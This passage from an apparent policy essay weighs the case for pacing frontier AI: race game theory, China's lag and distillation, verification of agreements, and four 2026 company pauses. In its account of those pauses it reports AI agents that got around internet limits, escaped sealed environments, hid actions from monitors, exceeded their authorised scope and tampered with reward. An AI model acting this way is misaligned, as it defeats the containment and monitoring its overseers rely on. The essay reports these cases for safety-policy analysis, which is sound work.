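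According to this argument, safety falls and then rises as a government learns more about AI. Its proponents call the low stretch the "valley of doom". A government at this stage understands how it could benefit from AI but not the harm AI could do to it, and may be more dangerous than one that ignores AI altogether.

This matters to anyone considering alerting politicians to AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% with an uninterested government, 25% with one in the valley and 5% with one that understands the danger. Alerting an uninterested government lowers the risk only if the government then has a better than even chance of getting through the valley. If the government is already in the valley, explaining the danger can only help. The Trump administration seems to be at least partly in the valley, since it wants to win the AI race and dismisses the fear of an AI takeover.

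The argument oversimplifies a little by treating understanding AI's military value and understanding its danger as stages of one process. A government could learn about the danger first, or learn about both and race anyway. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. Both superpowers knew how destructive the bomb was, but they didn't trust each other, and the plan failed. They did agree to limit missile defences in 1972, so understanding a danger sometimes leads to restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

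A serious disaster could also push a government either way. If terrorists used an AI system to make a virus, many people would conclude that their own side needed a stronger AI. If an AI system did similar damage without orders from anyone, people would find it harder to blame a human enemy.

The effect of government involvement may therefore change direction more than once as involvement grows. In one country, mandatory testing might cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16%, a secret military project might raise it to 24%, and an international project might cut it to 12%. We could then learn very little about whether a national project would help from evidence that testing does. Someone who fears a national project could still support testing, unless they expected testing to lead to one. That expectation is reasonable under soft nationalisation, because officials who already control security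 and permits need only a few more steps to take over. This is another reason to keep the agency that tests models separate from any that owns AI companies or buys from them.

### How pace and government affect each other

A government that joins in AI development will often speed it up. It can promise to buy huge numbers of chips, which encourages manufacturers to build more factories. It can also commission power stations and waive the environmental and planning rules that delay data centres. Forethought's international project would do all this so that it could carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI forward, which Forethought would accept in exchange for more power to stop and start development.

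The value of this trade depends on whether anyone would use the power to stop. Suppose, as in the earlier example about timing, that a year of safety research removes a twentieth of the risk while models are weak and half of it when they are nearly dangerous. A project that gives up one early year for the option of an extra late one would lower the risk if its leaders had more than about a one-in-ten chance of pausing. That is a fairly low threshold, but the example assumes that rivals don't speed up in response. The project would also be certain to speed up AI development, while its leaders might never pause, since they may have built it in order to win.

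Fast progress also limits what governments can do, because a law may be out of date by the time it passes. Bostrom agrees with Aschenbrenner that ordinary regulation alone can't keep up if AI improves fast enough. AI development would then need people who could use their own judgement as events unfolded, as in a military campaign, and the result would depend heavily on who those people were.

People who distrust powerful governments have a reason to want slower AI progress, though many of them oppose it. If AI advances gradually, legislators can pass limited rules, courts can review them and voters can change them. A frightened president is more likely to take emergency control if AI advances very quickly.

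The Forethought series also proposes a convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties on what to do next. Forethought isn't sure anyone could enforce it. A month is also very short for negotiating a treaty, so the plan would work much better if governments had drafts ready before the pause began.

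## Whether slowing one country gives the lead to another

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing it down, because they expect that China would not slow down too. In September 2026, President Trump gave this reason for rejecting the laboratories' calls for pacing. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

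If they are right, slower American development would mostly change who builds the first dangerous system, and the new builder might take fewer precautions. The most common objection to pacing is much weaker if Chinese developers would slow down too. The answer depends on what each country would want to do if the other slowed down, and on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

### Two versions of the race

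An AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the example from Carlsmith given earlier, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

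The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to survive in a world the rival controls. Carlsmith doesn't put a number on that, so the values here are illustrative and not his. Extinction is worth 0, your own victory is worth 1, and each country is equally likely to win if both rush. If losing is tolerable, a rival's victory is worth 0.5 to you and a shared outcome 0.75. If losing is intolerable, a rival's victory is worth 0, the same as extinction, and a shared outcome is worth 0.5.

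The table shows your country's expected value, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the worth of the world that survives. When losing is tolerable, each country can expect 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if both slow down, and (0.5 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 if both rush.

| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is tolerable, and you slow down | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Losing is tolerable, and you rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |
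| Losing is intolerable, and you slow down | 0.45 | 0 |
| Losing is intolerable, and you rush | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When losing is tolerable, your country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It is stable for both countries to slow down or for both to rush, because neither gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but will each go after a hare if they doubt the others. In this example, slowing down is the better choice if you think the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same.

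When losing is intolerable, rushing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries then rush and can expect 0.25 each, instead of the 0.45 they could expect if both slowed down. Each would rush even if it were certain that the other would slow down, so they would need an agreement that penalized cheating. But if the shared outcome were worth slightly more to each country, 0.56 instead of 0.5, slowing down would again be the best reply to a rival that slowed down.

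Whether a country rushes depends as much on how dangerous it thinks rushing is as on how it feels about its rival. Suppose a government thinks rushing carries only a 20% risk of extinction and going slowly a 5% risk. Even if it could tolerate losing, its expected payoff would be 0.8 if it rushed while its rival went slowly and 0.71 if both went slowly, so it would rush.

Carlsmith also mentions a more hopeful possibility, in which each project adds its own risk. If both countries built superintelligence, either system could kill everyone, and their failures were independent, humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving both. A country that could tolerate losing would then have an expected payoff of 0.15 from joining the race and 0.20 from letting the rival rush alone. It should slow down whether or not the rival does.

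All these versions assume that the first country to build superintelligence decides what happens next. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that AI development has no finish line and that competitors would copy any breakthrough. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If AI is similar, coming second matters less and the tolerable case is closer to the truth. But four years might be long enough to do something irreversible with a superintelligence, so it would be rash to rely on competitors catching up.

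### More competitors and more information

"Racing to the Precipice", a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models an AI race among any number of teams. Extra teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. A careful team has a fair chance against one careless rival but a much smaller one against nine. If skill mostly decides the race, cutting corners helps a team little, and extra rivals matter less.

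Knowing more about their own progress or each other's can also lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is one week behind also knows that skipping ten days of tests would put it ahead. If it knows only that the gap is somewhere between a day and two years, skipping the tests probably won't change the result, so it has less reason to take the risk.

This creates a problem for arms control, which usually relies on countries knowing more about each other. If inspectors reported that a rival's best model was only a week behind and the agreement later collapsed, that knowledge could make both sides more reckless. Reporting whether large data centres were training new models would be safer than reporting how good the existing ones were. Publishing estimates of the American lead carries a little of the same risk, though both governments can already read the public test scores.

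### How far behind is China?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk combined the best available estimates to predict what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It started with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have taken an average of about seven months to match American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch measures this gap using an index that combines scores from many tests. Its figures cover models released up to December 2025.

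Other measures give different answers:

- In April, Rogelberg (2026) reported that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, China had nearly closed the gap in chatbot performance.
- The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
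- A joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations.
- The Asia Society article says the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three.
- In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months. On one widely used index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47.

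Some of these differences come from the tests. Stanford's figure uses Arena scores, which depend on people choosing between two models' answers. Voters often can't see much difference between a strong model and a weaker one, and they preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56% of the time. A small gap in votes can therefore exist alongside a large gap on difficult tasks.

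Release dates also make the gap harder to measure. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world when it came out in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). A measurement taken in July would have shown the gap almost closed. American companies also keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead for this reason, but describes the figure as its author's personal estimate.

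Even with an exact figure for the gap, the United States would not know how long it could pause without losing its lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap, which most estimates report, is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will need to reach the present American level. If they are seven months behind and can keep up their speed without new American models to learn from, they would catch up seven months into an American pause. At half that speed, they would need 14 months.

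### How much Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk takes its estimate of this dependence from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about six and a half months of it through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

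In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. China denies extracting capabilities from American models.

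The technique works because learning from a good example takes less computing power than discovering the answer. American companies use more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. A follower can train its own model directly on the solutions those attempts produce. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

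The estimate that distillation recovers half the lead is shaky because it rests on little evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves a company several-fold in computing power but not tenfold. The two estimates are consistent. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth three and a quarter months, so recovering six and a half months is equivalent to having four times as much computing power. But Epoch relies partly on the same DeepSeek experiments, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

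Some researchers think distillation matters less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign data processing, and that the three companies in Anthropic's first report had very mixed gains from Claude. A company also still has to build its own training systems for reinforcement learning. A distilled model may do well on popular tests and worse on everything else, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

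ChinaTalk thinks companies that are behind benefit more from the leaders' work than the distillation figure suggests. A company a few months behind can buy the same training data for a fraction of the original price. It can also learn which research methods worked from published papers or careless conversation, and spies may steal what isn't disclosed. The leaders can learn from Chinese companies too, because those companies publish many of their methods and models. Epoch thinks copying research helps too little to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, whichever side does the copying.

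### Holding back models and limiting computing power

A rule that delays American releases would also affect the companies trying to catch up. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, the newest model Chinese companies could copy would be six months older. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap, and perhaps widen it, because American development would continue in private. But China might appear to the public to have caught up, because new Chinese models would be competing with older American ones. Politicians could then demand an end to the delays even though the American lead had not shrunk.

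Limits on computing power slow American development directly and affect Chinese companies only by leaving them less to copy. Suppose American companies start seven months ahead and then halve their speed for a year, so they make what was previously six months' progress. If Chinese progress owed nothing to American models, the lead would fall to one month. If Chinese companies could advance only by copying American models, the lead would stay at seven months. If half of their progress depended on American progress, they would make nine months' progress and the lead would fall to four months.

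The Institute for Progress figures can be used to estimate roughly how large a limit the United States could accept. The table is based on the assumptions that each halving of American computing power shortens the lead by three and a quarter months, and that following the leader always closes half of the remaining gap.

| Computing power American companies keep | Advantage over Chinese companies | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
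|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | None | None | None |

ChinaTalk thinks pacing would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, mainly because American companies could give up half of their computing power and lose less than two months of their lead. But if distillation recovers a fixed six and a half months of the lead rather than half of it, companies that kept a quarter of their computing power would have no lead left.

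The table also assumes that Chinese companies have no more chips than they do now. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips hold China back. It is much less certain about the years after that. A country's total computing power also matters less than how much of it one project can use. The AI Futures Project considered a scenario in which China pooled almost all of its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. The United States still had more, but its advantage was smaller than the national totals suggest.

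Limits on automated research may shrink a lead more than the table implies. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, and Epoch expects this to widen the gap in the next few years. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next would give up some of that advantage. It would also slow the part of AI development that most worries supporters of pacing, so they may think the loss is worthwhile.

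Many safety rules would delay AI development far less than any of these limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists requirements such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and describes them as relatively cheap. Someone who worries about China has little reason to oppose those rules, even if they reject every kind of slowdown.

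### If American companies stop the copying

Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced what distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

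These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming ability, because customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a follower can check the code by running it. The defences may therefore be weakest for programming, which may also be the most dangerous skill to copy because AI systems need it most to improve their successors.

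If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, perhaps towards the 13 months predicted from computing power alone, giving the United States more time to slow down. But any progress Chinese companies still made would be their own, so a delay in American releases would slow them less. Supporters of pacing therefore can't count on both the longest possible lead and a rival that stops whenever America does.

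Chinese companies might also rely less on copying other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling them. One report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Another said he thought copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would make it hard to pull ahead. The article compares this risk with the experience of the Soviet Union, which copied American chips exactly and remained dependent on American inventions.

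A long American slowdown could push other Chinese companies towards original research, because they would have less to copy. Their present dependence on American models is therefore better evidence about a slowdown of several months than one of several years. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation they distill, and that this could matter more once models can speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training. If such models can keep Chinese AI advancing without new American ones, a slowdown that begins later would hold China back less.

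### What Chinese officials and experts have said

The Chinese government responded to the September calls for pacing by accusing the companies of "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. In his essay calling for pacing, Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. A Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a request that China accept second place.

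In the terms of the game, China can take Amodei's statement as a sign that Americans consider a Chinese victory close to intolerable. He may sincerely believe this, but it gives China more reason to expect the United States to race.

Chinese experts gave more detailed answers at a December forum in Hong Kong covered by The Free Press Journal. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with interests of their own. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't prevented innovation.

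Their position is closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggest. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which could include some forms of recursive self-improvement. Gong wants to require companies to report incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a good argument for slowing down near dangerous abilities, though he wasn't reported as saying so. None of the three was negotiating for the Chinese government, so their remarks don't commit it to anything.

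Americans disagree about whether a bigger lead would make Chinese cooperation more likely. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that the Communist Party would be much more willing to cooperate on safety if American models were comfortably ahead. Anthropic also wants democracies to secure a "commanding lead" by 2028, partly to avoid a destabilising close race. Anthropic would profit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its argument deserves extra scrutiny.

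Qian doubts that any lead would ever feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing leads Americans to treat every Chinese success as proof that China is catching up, even in areas that matter little to frontier AI. If she is right, a policy of getting ahead before slowing down would never lead to a slowdown. One remedy would be to specify in advance how large the lead must be and how it will be measured.

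### The talks, and what an agreement would need

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. By December, the status of both was unclear. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

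Gong suggested that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Such an agreement would be useful even without any limit on development. If a swarm of AI agents attacked a Chinese bank from American servers, for example, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But a notification system can't verify a slowdown, because each government learns only what the other chooses to report.

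To verify a slowdown, inspectors would have to track advanced chips, as in the ten-year chip plan. Carlsmith mentions declarations and inspections like those in other arms control agreements, chips that could report their location, and methods for proving what a computer has been used to train.

Research into better training methods is much harder to monitor because it needs less equipment. If better methods keep halving the required computing power every eight months, a cheat with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With 1%, it would take about four and a half years. The eight-month figure is an estimate, and across its full range, the cheat with 10% would need about one and a half to four years. An agreement could allow for this by lowering its limit on computing power each year.

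Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident in such an agreement for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. Ruling out every small research project for that long would require the kind of intrusive surveillance Bostrom warns about.

The countries would also need a way to resume development, which brings back the problem of showing sensitive methods to foreign inspectors. The leading country has the most to lose from revealing its methods. An agreement that only stopped development would avoid this problem at first, but it wouldn't settle how the pause should end.

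Finally, each country would want to know how it could respond if the other expelled the inspectors. They could build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its computing power. The threat might make both governments more willing to trust each other, but carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers. It would be less necessary if a country that restarted training needed a year to gain a dangerous lead, because the other would have time to restart its own development. Threatening to do that is much safer than threatening to bomb a data centre.

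## Whether extra time is turned into safety

A delay helps only if safety improves faster, relative to capability, than it would have without the delay. The fair comparison is between two moments when models are equally capable rather than between two dates, because safety researchers usually make some progress in six months whether or not anyone slows down.

Suppose a company solves 10 safety problems a month, and each month of capability progress creates 12 new ones. If it stops all capability work for two months while its safety team continues as normal, it ends with 20 fewer unsolved problems and a model that is no more capable. But suppose half of the capability work continues, and the safety team works at half speed because the halt has also stopped its experiments. Over the two months, the company solves 10 problems and creates 12. Without the halt, it would have reached the same model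 and the same two extra problems in one month, so the delay added a month without improving safety.

During a pause, alignment researchers can look for the causes of bad behaviour, security engineers can repair the systems that contain a model, and evaluators can build tests for faults that earlier tests missed. Legislators can use the time too, but they need far more of it, and Congress could hardly write a law in two weeks. Developers can also do capability work that outsiders don't see, such as finding more efficient training methods to use when the pause ends.

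### Four slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work in 2026. These episodes are the closest available thing to natural experiments, which are events that nobody planned as a test but that may serve as one. The table compares four of these episodes, based mainly on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

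| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the Astra model had critical cyber abilities | An agent got around limits on internet access | Claude models gained access to real systems during tests | No incident, but a higher safety standard for the next model |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Outside cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks |
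| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and product work | Work with less capable models, which the halt didn't cover | Training in lower-risk environments | Smaller-scale research |
| Outside checks | METR and Redwood Research studied the attack, not the pause | METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs to flaws they found | As of August 31, METR's review was only planned | Embedded evaluators had started work, but nobody outside saw the original schedule |

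### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

The August slowdown was much larger. Early that month, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules it first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So a rule written years earlier helped slow development, but OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether it applied and decided when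 it had met the conditions.

During the two-week halt, engineers isolated training environments more tightly and extended monitoring to uses of the models that OpenAI had not monitored before. The new system scans a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, which should have reduced the halt's damage to that work.

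The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If it covered all of a company's training, and training became three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier example about overhangs, it would cause a one-time delay of about two months. The real delay is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the training, but a lasting safety standard could still easily slow a company down more than a two-week halt does.

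OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and published encouraging results four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had tested whether models given the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

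These results provide little evidence about the effect of the pause because they compare two different models, not one model before and after it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which involved pretraining and so must have begun well before August. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company had recently lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems. Those departures may have left it with fewer people able to use any extra time well.

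### The September halt

An incident on September 20 tested the August repairs. In a training task, an OpenAI agent was supposed to find facts about a person who had written a blog post, using only a stored, offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

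OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. According to Business Standard, this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent did little with its access. But OpenAI had argued that the training was safe by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet, and the August work had not made that assumption true.

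OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run and paused the rest. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on the date of the incident. If OpenAI decided on the wider halt on September 25, as Condon's account suggests, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days.

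During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from sealed environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents on other tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

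This is better evidence of useful work than the Astra results, because OpenAI found specific holes and says it closed them before training resumed. It also shows that many holes remained after the August work. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several more flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not confirmed this.

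Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for how well it stayed within scope. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, and developers may need time for each generation rather than one long pause. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or training its successor.

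### What Anthropic did with the time

Anthropic's most useful delay may have been one that stopped very little training. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", which give a model tasks and score its attempts. A badly built environment can reward cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to judge each environment its automated systems flagged.

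In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments and returned them to use only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

Anthropic later ran an experiment that helps show how much such repairs matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sealed environment and attack other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model without this training behaved much less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

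This is good evidence that removing faulty environments makes models safer, and a month is enough time to remove many of them. But the April freeze probably achieved less than the experiment suggests, because the experiment concentrated the faulty environments in one model's training. The experiment also doesn't show that a company has to stop training to make the repairs. Anthropic might have achieved as much by hiring more reviewers earlier.

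The repairs were also incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic's security work in the spring had largely failed to cover evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' systems. Three of the incidents behind the summer pause happened in such an environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. During the pause, Anthropic built detectors to catch models trying to escape, first for tests and then for training. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments had still not been reviewed.

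The delay announced in November is different because it was meant to prevent trouble. Mathur reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it now examines major new training methods for safety before using them, in particular whether they would make models harder to monitor.

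Moving senior staff takes them off other work, so it is a better sign than a postponed date alone. A company that was only waiting for chips or money would have less reason to do it. But pretraining isn't due to start until January, and nobody can yet judge whether the delay will make the next model safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They could eventually help settle this if they get fuller access than Zvi says they have so far.

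### Why these pauses can't show what a general slowdown would do

All four slowdowns were short. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 27% in six. Differences that small would be hard to detect in any measure of safety, particularly since companies don't stop all their work at once.

The 2026 pauses also affected one company at a time, so competition gave each company a reason to restart quickly. A general slowdown would weaken that pressure, so companies might use the time more carefully. They might also use it less well if a long halt dispersed their research teams or cut safety researchers off from new models. We can't tell from those pauses which is more likely.

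It's also unclear what would have happened without the pauses. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed serious incidents, and the companies would probably have improved their security after those incidents even if they had kept training. To measure the effect of a pause, researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't pause after similar incidents, but there are too few companies for that.

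Most of the work in these pauses was on security, which suits a short pause because an engineer can find an open connection, close it and check that it stays closed. The main argument for a long slowdown is about alignment, where researchers may need years and don't know what a finished solution would look like. The pauses show that a few weeks can be useful, but they are poor evidence about what a year or two would achieve. The lack of an alignment breakthrough during an 11-day halt is likewise no evidence against a longer one.

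### AI systems that do safety research

How much a company can do with extra time will increasingly depend on its AI systems. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, and its agents have already found flaws its staff didn't know about. Claude is helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own more secure versions.

An August 2026 study tested automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research, on ten target failures. For seven of these, it compared the systems' ideas with those of 28 human researchers. A test like this can show whether AI helps correct faults that people have already identified, but not whether it would notice faults that everyone has missed. Seven comparisons are also too few to support firm conclusions about alignment research as a whole.

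If AI systems do become good at this work, a delay now, while they are weaker, would achieve less than a delay later, which weakens the case for slowing down early. But even excellent AI assistants would need time to run experiments, and people would need time to check the results. Those needs strengthen the case for slowing down once strong models exist.

It also matters whether AI speeds up safety research more than capability research. In the example at the start of this section, the company solves 10 problems a month and creates 12, so its backlog grows by two. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the backlog grows by eight a month. If it makes safety research four times as fast but capability research only twice as fast, the company solves 40 problems a month and creates 24, so the backlog shrinks by 16 a month without any delay.

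Safety research may well gain less, because an agent can prove it has found a security flaw by breaking in, but nobody has an equally simple way to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Anthropic's trouble with its training environments arose partly because people couldn't judge the warnings fast enough, and faster AI researchers would give them more to judge. A model that had learned to chase high scores might also cheat at alignment research, for instance by making a fault harder to detect instead of removing it.

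A useful slowdown would therefore hold back the next generation of models while letting safety researchers work with the current one. OpenAI's September halt only partly did this, because it covered evaluations and tool use as well as training, and so presumably stopped some safety experiments. That made sense for a few days while OpenAI secured its systems, but a year-long halt of the same kind would waste much of the time.

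### Releasing new models while calling for pacing

One objection is that the companies that endorsed pacing have kept releasing stronger models. When Anthropic supported the employees' letter in July, it said the world needed tools to pace development "so society can prepare" (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and on September 1 it announced that Astra would be available soon.

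The companies reply that pacing was never supposed to mean stopping. Amodei defines it as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave a similar definition in August. Axios quoted her saying that pacing means "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay, whether companies take that time by choice or because they have to.

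This answers the charge of hypocrisy. A company can release a model that meets its standards and hold back one that doesn't without contradicting itself, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. But the definition makes a promise to pace very hard to break. A company that sets its own standard and decides when it has met that standard can claim to be pacing even if it never delays anything.

The AI Futures Project defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. Outsiders could check this more easily, because such a system either exists by a given date or doesn't. Under this definition, what a company has built in private matters more than what it has released to the public. The looser definition would be equally testable only if a company published its safety standard and planned schedule before training began, and let an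 outsider confirm both.

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of pacing. Within a company, managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the industry needs coordination that others can verify. Anthropic's own delays are of the first kind, and they don't stop a strong new release from pushing competitors to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", but thinks the leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices. Zvi replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, and that the safety practices it wants them to copy remain "woefully inadequate".

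## Whether governments have used their power over AI for safety

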